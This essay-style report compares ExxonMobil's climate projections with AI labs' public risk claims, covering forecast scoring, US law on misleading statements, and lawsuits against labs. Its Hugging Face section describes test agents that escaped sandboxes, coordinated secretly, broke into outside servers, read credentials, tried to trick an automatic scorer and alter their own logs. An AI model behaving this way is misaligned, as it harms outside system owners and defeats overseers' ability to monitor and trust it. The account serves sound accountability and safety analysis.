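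A projection can also miss because its authors misjudged how much carbon dioxide the world would emit, even if they got the physics right. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, had dealt with this problem when they tested academic and government models. They argued that climate modelers cannot be expected to predict economic growth or human behavior. Their solution was to compare warming with radiative forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square meter:

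implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, so the result is the warming, in degrees, that would accompany a doubling. Supran and colleagues applied the consistency test to both this measure and warming over time.

One weakness of the test is that vague forecasts pass more easily than precise ones, because wide error bars allow almost any outcome. Three of the 12 graphs and tables had no error bars, and two of those three failed on warming over time. One was Exxon's 1982 projection, which narrowly failed even though it was close to the actual warming.

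A skill score avoids this problem by measuring how much a forecast improves on a simple alternative. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy over a reference forecast, as a share of the gain that a perfect forecast would achieve. A perfect forecast has no error. If the reference is a forecast of no warming at all, the formula is therefore:

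skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of a forecast of no change)

The error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. Suppose the world warms by 0.20 °C per decade and a scientist predicted 0.25 °C. The scientist's error is 0.05 °C, a quarter of the no-change forecast's error of 0.20 °C, so the skill is 75%. A prediction of 0.40 °C would have a skill of zero, and anything higher would have negative skill.

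| | Warming over time | Warming relative to forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Projections consistent with observations | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Graphs and tables consistent with observations | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Average skill, all 16 projections | 67% | 67% |
| Average skill, the company's own 12 | 72% | 75% |
| Average skill, academic and government models | 69% | 69% |

The study of ExxonMobil's warming projections found that 63 to 83% of them were accurate, depending on whether one counts scenarios or graphs. Their average skill score was 67%, which means that their typical error was about a third of what a forecast of no warming would have produced. Given how much the planet warmed, that forecast was easy to beat, so the comparison with independent scientists is more informative. ExxonMobil's projections averaged 0.20 °C of warming per decade, and the independent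 ones averaged 0.19 °C. On this evidence, the company's scientists knew about as much as their colleagues elsewhere.

The 16 projections are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because seven came from a single model run under different assumptions. Their accuracy also varied. One from 1985 scored 99% on warming over time, and the one in the 1982 briefing to managers scored 82%. The earliest, from Black's 1977 briefing to the Management Committee, was the first to reach the top of the company. It predicted far too much warming and scored −22%, which means it was less accurate than assuming no warming.

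A forecast that later proves right also doesn't show how confident the forecasters could justifiably have been at the time. The company scientists' error ranges are better evidence. Their uncertainty averaged about ±21%, compared with ±16% for independent researchers, and none of their ranges included zero human-caused warming. Ten internal reports and one paper from 1979 to 1985 estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable. Their median estimate was the year 2000, give or take five years. The UN climate panel announced in 1995 that the warming had been detected.

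Some of the company's public statements look bad beside these forecasts. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. Exxon's 1982 projection implied a difference of 1.3 °C, so the company had once had an answer, but the projection was 33 years old by then and Tillerson may never have read it.

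Two of the three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, which is a reason to check their choices. This is fairly easy because the original graphs and the temperature records are public.

### What a test of a lab's forecasts would need

A similar study of a frontier lab would start with dated forecasts that staff wrote before the outcome was known. Each forecast would have to be about something measurable, such as a model's score on a particular test by a particular month, or the number of serious incidents in a quarter. It would also have to include its assumptions, because a lab may correctly predict a capability for a given amount of computing power and then buy twice as much, just as a climate modeler may model the physics correctly but assume the wrong emissions.

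Risk forecasts are also hard to judge because a lab can act on them and prevent the predicted harm. If a lab expects its next model to break out of test environments and strengthens those environments in time, the absence of a breakout does not show that the forecast was wrong. To judge the forecast, researchers would need to know which safeguards the forecasters had assumed.

Many such forecasts would be probabilities. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a lab's staff privately gave a 70% chance that a model would pass some threshold by June, outside forecasters gave 40%, and the model passed. The staff's error is 0.09 and the outsiders' is 0.36. The staff's error is 75% lower, so their skill relative to the outsiders is 75%. One success like this could easily be luck,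 so a fair test needs many forecasts.

It is better to compare a lab's forecasts with outsiders' forecasts from the same date than with an assumption of no change, which almost any forecast would beat in a field that improves every few months. Comparing them with outsiders' forecasts also helps show whether the lab knew something the public did not.

To judge what a lab knew, researchers would need all of its forecasts, or a random sample of them. If hundreds of employees have made predictions in documents and messages, some will have been right, and a leaked memo containing one of those correct predictions would make the lab look better informed than it was. Researchers would also need to know who received each forecast, since an accurate prediction that only one engineer saw is different from one the board discussed.

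AI forecasts can be checked sooner than climate forecasts. Researchers waited decades to judge Exxon's projections, but they may be able to check a lab's predictions about its next model within months.

Agreeing on the outcome is harder. Supran and colleagues could average five temperature records that measure much the same thing. Measures of AI capability can give conflicting results even for one model. Mowshowitz compared two of Anthropic's results for its internal Model 2. On a general index of capabilities, the model was ahead by only about a month's normal progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A forecast of modest progress would therefore look right if judged by the index but not by the test.

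Labs can also change what they measure. In August 2026, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz objected that the new weapons threshold covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to the same danger. Anyone scoring an old staff forecast about "reaching the threshold" would have to use the threshold's wording at the time of the forecast.

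AI also has no settled outside authority on what was known when. Supran and Oreskes could use the dates of the UN climate panel's conclusions to decide which of ExxonMobil's doubts to excuse. The nearest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts first published in 2025, but it largely describes where the evidence is thin and where experts disagree. The labs hold much of the best evidence about the newest models. Researchers therefore have no agreed date after which a lab's doubts stopped being reasonable.

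### A 10% chance of extinction and a "low" risk rating

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly toward self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, responded publicly that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to have one.

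A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The two statements may look like a private alarm and a public reassurance.

But the two assessments cover different risks. Anthropic rated the risk of harm from misaligned actions by its own existing models, including Model 2, as of July 15. Hubinger was estimating the danger from AI in general over ten years, including systems that nobody has built yet. He also said he considered the risk from current models low, so he agreed with Anthropic about the risk it had rated.

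Both can be true if the risk rises over time. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in ten thousand this year and doubles every year. Over ten years it adds up to about 10%, with roughly half of that in the final year. These numbers are only an illustration, but anyone who expects AI to become much more powerful will put most of the danger in later years.

The two questions overlap in one place, because Anthropic's assessment included ways today's models could harm future ones, such as by poisoning their training data. If Hubinger thought much of his 10% came from this kind of harm, his estimate would be hard to reconcile with the rating, but nothing in his public comments suggests he did. The rating is also a word rather than a number, so even an estimate of the same risk would be hard to compare with it.

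Hubinger's post is good evidence of what a senior specialist believes, but weaker evidence of what Anthropic knows. Courts treat an employee's knowledge of facts as the company's, but a probability about the next decade is a judgment that colleagues may not share. Hubinger also published his post, so the public could read it alongside the rating. It would have been evidence of a gap if he had written internally that current models posed a high risk while the company published "low", or if Anthropic had publicly dismissed the long-term danger while its senior staff privately put it at 10%.

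Coxon alleged that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "in the press to sound sensible", but wrote that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If he is right, they describe the same risk differently in public and in private. Some leaders have voiced alarm in public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for example, called for "extreme caution" that same week. But these leaders could still be more worried in private. To test the allegation, researchers would need to compare dated private messages from particular people with what those people told journalists at the time.

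## When a public statement about risk is misleading

Even if Coxon's allegation is true, the executives may never have lied. Someone can admit fear to colleagues and sound calm in the press without saying anything false in either setting. Falsehood is only one way a public claim can differ from an internal finding, and it is often the easiest to prove.

A statement is misleading if it is likely to leave a reasonable audience with a false belief about something material (important enough to change a decision). A statement can mislead even if its words are true and the speaker is sincere. In everyday use, deception also requires intent, but American consumer law uses the term whether or not there was intent.

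### Seven forms of gap

The table describes an invented lab. Its new model escaped its sandbox in 12 of 400 test runs, each time through the same faulty setting.

| Form | What the invented lab does | Evidence needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Publishes that the model has never left its sandbox | The test result, with a date before the statement |
| Omission of a known finding | Reports that the model stayed inside in all 150 runs of the standard test, and leaves out the other 250 | The missing result, and a reason to think it would change readers' minds |
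| Shift of emphasis | Mentions the escapes on page 180 and fills the summary with improvements to the sandbox | A comparison of what internal and public documents dwell on |
| Different messages to different audiences | Tells a regulator about the escapes and tells customers only that containment is strong | Statements to both audiences from about the same time |
| Late disclosure | Reports the escapes accurately, five months after launch | The date on which staff understood the result |
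| Promise not kept | Continues internal use after promising to suspend it if the model ever escaped | The wording of the promise and a record of what the lab did |
| Overstated danger | Advertises a model that can break out of any computer system | The test result, which involved a single faulty setting |

Every summary leaves out most results, so an omission is misleading only if the missing result would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. The invented lab's omission is misleading because all 12 escapes happened in the runs it left out.

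How late a disclosure is depends on when the lab learned of the incident. The public heard about Anthropic's January 2026 break-in more than half a year after it happened, but only weeks after staff found the transcripts.

A broken promise is a gap between a lab's public claims and its conduct. It is also a gap between claims and findings once the lab knows it has broken the promise and lets people go on relying on it. Whether a lab has broken a promise can depend on the promise's wording. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not.

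Claims about emphasis are the hardest to settle, because they depend on what the reader expected. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company must give investors before it first sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages were about risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei’s reputation* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", since it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem. Anyone who alleges a shift of emphasis has to state the baseline,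 because the S-1 is alarming compared with a normal company's filing but mild compared with Hubinger's 10%.

A lab can also tell different audiences different things without misleading anyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably dangerous. Investors and governments ask about different risks, so we should expect the answers to differ. There is a gap if a lab tells only one audience something about a risk that would change the other's decision.

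Overstatement can do harm as well. A legislator who believes the invented lab's advertisement may write rules for a model that doesn't exist.

### The legal tests

Several American laws apply to statements like these. They differ in what the speaker must have known, how important the statement must be, and whether anyone must have suffered harm.

| Rule | Knowledge or intent | Importance | Harm |
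|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not required, but reasonable good-faith statements are exempt | Material, and about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, their compliance with their own framework | Not required |
| California's Unfair Competition Law, on fraudulent practices | Not required | Likely to deceive members of the public | Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property; the state need not show harm |
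| Federal Trade Commission's deception standard | Not required | Likely to affect a consumer's choice | No proof of actual injury required |
| Securities law, Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | Important to a reasonable investor | Investors who sue must show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it |
| Securities law, Section 11 (share-sale filings) | Not required of the company | Important to a reasonable investor | Buyers can recover losses unless the company shows another cause |

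Of these, only SB 53 is specific to frontier labs. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, bars frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about the catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

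The ban is narrower than it sounds, because California (2025) defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. A false claim that a chatbot never encourages self-harm would fall outside the ban. The text isn't limited to statements that play down a risk, but a lab accused of inventing a danger could argue that nobody could have foreseen it, so it isn't a catastrophic risk under the law.

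The exception covers a statement only if it was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". It does not protect an executive who sincerely believed a claim but ignored the test results, or one who knew that a plausible claim was untrue. Anthropic's July 2026 description of its break-ins as mainly an operational failure would test the exception, if the incidents were serious enough for the law to apply. The company seems to have believed the description, but it later judged its claims about the models' beliefs too strong. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to publish before checking further, given that waiting would have delayed news of the incidents.

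Amendments to the bill added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from large developers, so smaller frontier developers are subject to the ban but not the fine. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, so a single maximum fine would be less than 0.001% of that.

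California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the California Attorney General's *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* describes its language as intentionally broad. A true statement can violate the law if it is likely to deceive the public. The law can also apply to statements outside conventional advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit over press releases and letters in which Nike had defended working conditions in the factories that made its shoes. The same reasoning could allow a suit over a lab's blog post about its safeguards. The law is one of two grounds for the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI.

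A case under the Unfair Competition Law does not have to allege concealment. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings of catastrophe as accurate: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The plaintiffs allege that the companies are building something they cannot control, which is a complaint about the companies' conduct rather than about a gap between what they know and what they tell the public.

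The Federal Trade Commission enforces consumer protection law nationally. Under its 1983 standard, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and to affect their choices. The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A lab that advertised a model as "tested safe for children" without testing it could therefore face action from the agency even if the model turned out to be safe.

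Rules against misleading statements are harder to apply to complete silence. International Harvester knew for years that its tractors could spray hot fuel on their drivers but failed to warn them adequately. In 1984 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled that this was unfair but not deceptive, because the company had said nothing that the omission made misleading. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court similarly held that under Rule 10b-5, which prohibits securities fraud, a company is liable for half-truths but not for pure omissions. Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes companies liable for leaving legally required facts out of share-sale filings.

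A company can mislead investors by warning that a harm could happen when it knows that the harm already has. Such a warning may leave them worse informed than before. After Alphabet, Google's parent company, discovered a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network, it told investors that its risk factors had not changed materially. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over that statement. Labs that sell shares will face this problem whenever they describe loss of control as a possibility after an internal incident.

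### Why vague praise escapes

All these laws work much better against specific claims than general ones. "We monitor every internal agent around the clock" is false if the logs show an unmonitored hour, but "We take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove with any log. Courts call such vague self-praise puffery and generally assume that reasonable people do not rely on it.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer over how it had described its legal compliance policies, after regulators found serious failures. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the descriptions were too generic for an investor to rely on. The "may consider" clauses in safety frameworks are similarly generic. SB 53 has no separate rule on puffery, or vague praise, but a court could well reach the same result by finding such statements immaterial.

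A general statement can imply a specific claim in context. If a reporter asks whether a model has ever attacked an outside company and an executive replies that the lab's containment is excellent, a listener will reasonably take that to mean "no".

The candid lab takes the greater legal risk here, because a plaintiff can check every number it publishes. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* disagreed about whether the law's ban on misleading statements would push labs to say less about catastrophic risk. One thought the ban did more good than harm if labs also had to make sufficiently detailed statements, which the law's reporting duties probably ensure. Researchers measuring gaps should code vague praise as taking no position on a risk, because coding it as a denial would produce gaps that the words don't support.

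### Withholding details without hiding a risk

Labs are sometimes justified in staying silent about a risk. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could also easily check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovered keys.

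On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, and they said they would not publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery.

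The companies withheld details but disclosed the risk. Someone in charge of a bank's computers could learn from the statement that some current encryption is flawed and that the newer post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are not affected. The companies also said they were moving up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. If they had only repeated the standard advice to adopt post-quantum encryption, the advice would have been just as sound, but readers would not have known there was a new reason to hurry.

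The case for secrecy is stronger for some of the details the companies withheld than for others. Publishing the methods would directly help attackers. Naming the affected algorithms would show attackers where to look, but it would also show defenders what to replace first. Bitcoin owners, for instance, authorize payments with signatures based on elliptic curves, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies did not disclose whether that mathematics is affected. The case is weakest for the timelines. Dates might hint at how quickly a model can find such a flaw, but outsiders would need them to check that the companies had reported the flaws "promptly", and the companies gave no separate reason for withholding the dates.

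The public also has to take the severity of the weaknesses on trust. The companies wrote that they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Three days earlier, according to The Rupture Brief, the National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while reporting no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement with two other federal bodies. These statements can all be true, because an adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them when an attack becomes practical, which endangers secrets that must be kept for years. But the emphasis differed enough to confuse people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the labs and officials coordinated their messages.

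SB 53 offers a useful standard for withholding information, though it applies only to documents that labs publish to comply with the law. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The joint statement meets part of this standard, since readers know roughly what is missing, but it contains no commitment to keep a record or publish one later. Security researchers who report a software flaw often set a deadline of about 90 days, after which they publish. Replacing the internet's cryptography takes much longer than fixing one program, so a delay of years could be reasonable. In the meantime, the labs could give an outside body a sealed, dated account of the discovery, which would let others check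 the timeline later without helping attackers now.

### Telling caution from deception

Honest scientists also round off figures, leave things out, and hedge, as Exxon's scientists did in their 1982 briefing. If every qualification or omission counted as a gap, a researcher could find gaps at any laboratory.

This objection is often decisive for a single document. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of it in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about statements of opinion in a share-sale filing. The Court held that an opinion is not necessarily misleading just because the company knew a fact that pointed the other way. It can be misleading if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reader would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes it is obeying the law but has not consulted a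 lawyer. By the same reasoning, a lab that calls a risk "low" does not mislead anyone merely because one of its researchers disagrees. The statement might be misleading if the lab never ran the relevant tests, or if the people who ran them rejected the rating.

Omissions across many documents can show whether a lab tends to leave out bad news. Suppose that half the results in a lab's files are alarming and half reassuring, and that its system cards leave out 20 of them. If staff chose without regard to content, about 10 of the 20 would be alarming, and the chance of 17 or more being alarming would be about one in 800. To make this comparison, researchers would need to count all the results in the files, because if most of them are alarming, most omissions will be too, even without bias. A clear imbalance shows bias but not intent, since people who hope that their product is safe can drop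 bad news without noticing.

Evidence of intent has to come from how the people involved treated specific findings. A cautious scientist is about as uncertain in private as in public, so it would be suspicious if a lab's managers called a result too preliminary to publish and, in the same week, relied on it to move their own systems off a vulnerable network. How a lab responds to an error is also evidence. If it leaves a statement uncorrected after learning that it is wrong, it can no longer blame the error on haste. Anthropic corrected its July account of the break-ins in September, which counts against the idea that it had set out to mislead.

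The most direct evidence would be a series of drafts in which a finding is deleted, with a comment explaining why. The comment could show whether the reason was scientific, such as a small sample, or commercial, such as concern that the finding would hurt the launch. Such comments are hard to get even in a lawsuit, because lawyers often review these drafts and American courts generally let companies withhold confidential legal advice.

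## Whether the record of AI labs so far shows a gap

The argument that AI labs resemble ExxonMobil has four premises: the labs have better evidence about the risks of AI than the public does, this evidence shows more danger than the public knows of, the labs' public claims understate the danger, and the labs gain by understating it. All four must be true for the comparison to hold. It would not fit a lab that knows more than the public but reports it fairly, or one that carelessly plays down a risk it never investigated.

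Nobody outside the labs has a body of internal documents comparable to Exxon's 32 memos. The best substitute is the record of one episode in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports about the break-in, and in November California sued OpenAI, partly over what the company had told the public about its safeguards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

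Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The models ran in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

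OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that stored software packages. They also found a way to reach the internet through the service and shared it on this improvised message board. By July 4 their activity had crashed the service. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

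Over the following days they got into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved between July 7 and July 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, and that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning showed that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer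 worked so that they could trick it into accepting their cheating as honest work. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the investigators concluded that the agents were not after the answers, which they could already produce. The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

The agents' effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around. But the finding is more troubling than a theft of test answers, which is how the incident is commonly described, because a lab that relies on logs to learn what its agents do has a problem if the agents try to edit those logs.

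### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the public's rights. He is seeking an order to change these practices, the profits OpenAI made from them, and $2,500 for each violation.

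The table sets the assurances that the California Attorney General attributes to OpenAI beside the facts he alleges and OpenAI's own published account.

| Assurance, as California describes it | What California alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI monitors its models robustly and watches experimental tests constantly | It ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks | A June alert led staff to the message board, and they let the test continue. OpenAI discovered the July break-in about a week after it happened |
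| Its sandboxes are strong enough to keep models from breaking out and doing damage | Agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems, and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | Agents reached the internet in May and again in July, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| It has appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and testing models | It ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its products have |

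Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If that is true, OpenAI broke a promise as well as giving an inaccurate assurance.

OpenAI has confirmed much of what happened in July, so the case will depend heavily on what it had promised. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases the assurances, but a court will need their exact words and dates. An attack that went unnoticed for a week would contradict a promise to watch every test constantly, but not a general statement that OpenAI monitors its models, because a monitor can miss things.

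OpenAI gave Bonta's office a count of more than 80 losses of control. The count is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as a loss of control or how many tests it ran. For example, an agent that reads a public web page against instructions and an agent that breaks into a hospital's computer systems could each count once.

When OpenAI learned of these incidents matters even more. After July, the company searched its old transcripts with monitors it had improved using lessons from the break-in, and it may have found many of the 80 only then. If so, they would show that its earlier assurances were wrong, but not that it knew this at the time. Whom OpenAI told once it had the count also matters. Bonta alleges that the company has refused to give his office details of all the incidents it knows about and has answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

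OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that since the break-in the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behavior, citing its technical report, the independent investigation and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The company also cited notices to affected organizations and a new framework for disclosing misalignment (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

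Most of this reply concerns what OpenAI did after the break-in, while the charge of deception is largely about what it had told people before. Still, OpenAI doesn't concede a point by leaving it out of a press statement, as it might in a legal defense.

Pusateri also argued that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. He has a point about the industry. Anthropic and Meta reported that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and METR documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was unusually reckless. But if OpenAI told the public that its sandboxes would contain its models, the failures at other labs don't make that claim more accurate.

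### What OpenAI knew and what it failed to notice

OpenAI's reports make it possible to separate these for most of the important dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw both |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | Staff on call traced it to agents using the message board and decided not to stop the test |
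| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after the service crashed | The leaders in charge of the response did not realize that the message board existed or mattered |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaked | Apparently nobody |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI contacted it | Apparently nobody connected the breach to OpenAI's agents |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led to an investigation | Investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced this the next day |

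OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on July 17 is good evidence that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack, because it wrote as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. In California's complaint, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, whereas OpenAI credits its own alert on July 19. Under either account, the company did not detect the attack while it was happening.

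OpenAI announced the connection the day after making it, so there was hardly any gap between what it knew about the attack itself and what it told the public.

Containment is different because, from late May, at least one OpenAI team knew that agents had reached the internet from places where they should have had no access. By the usual rule that an employee's knowledge counts as the company's, OpenAI knew this too. If it was telling the public then that its sandboxes kept models in, its own findings contradicted the claim for about eight weeks. The claim's age would be little defense, because a company that leaves an assurance on its website after learning that it is wrong is still making it.

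The staff who saw the early signs may not have thought they were important. An agent that reaches the internet during a test can look like a configuration error, and the people on call in June decided it was not worth stopping the test. OpenAI's report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That describes a failure to understand a finding or pass it on, rather than a decision to hide it.

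OpenAI is also the main source for what its staff knew in May and June, because the independent investigators focused on one week in July. The company wrote that it was still reviewing how it had detected and responded to the earlier activity. Messages between the team that saw the agents in May and its managers would be much better evidence, and California may obtain them if the suit continues.

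California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI knew its statements were wrong, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't require knowledge or intent. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint, points out that the fraud claim also covers the agents' use of stolen credentials and impersonation to get into other companies' systems. OpenAI could therefore lose without anyone having shown that, like ExxonMobil, it knew more about the risks than it told the public. It could also settle or win on legal grounds even if its staff had known more.

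The dispute over the subpoena may prove more revealing. Vinyas argues that if OpenAI has obstructed the investigation, it is hard to believe its public posts about the importance of transparency are sincere. But companies often resist broad subpoenas for ordinary legal reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or confidential legal advice. A court can settle the matter by comparing what Bonta asked for with what OpenAI gave him.

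### The other lawsuits

Eight states sued OpenAI together on October 14, 2026, over the safety of ChatGPT. Boone reports that they allege the chatbot harms children and misleads adults, for instance by giving unsafe medical advice, feeding users' paranoia, or coaching them in suicide and violence. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve the model.

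These allegations concern an ordinary consumer product, so the evidence of a gap would be more familiar. The states would need test results or complaint records, dated before OpenAI presented the product as safe, that show its staff had seen these harms. Even if examples of bad conversations show that ChatGPT was dangerous, they can't show when OpenAI found out.

Vinyas observes that most of the other state suits also cite the escaped agents, mainly to argue that OpenAI hid the incidents and their implications from ChatGPT's users. That claim seems harder to prove than California's, which treats the victims as the general public and the owners of servers that such agents could attack. A user who wants help with homework might not care that a research model broke out of a test, but a server owner has a much better reason to care.

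The Midas Project has made a narrower accusation, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments for dangers such as loss of control but has not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

The suit four nonprofits filed on November 12 covers five developers and aims to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The nonprofits list incidents at more than one lab, alleging, for example, that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

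The ExxonMobil comparison fits this suit poorly. ExxonMobil's critics accused it of telling the public that climate science was unsettled, but Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs call the AI companies "frank" about the danger.

### Resignations and court records

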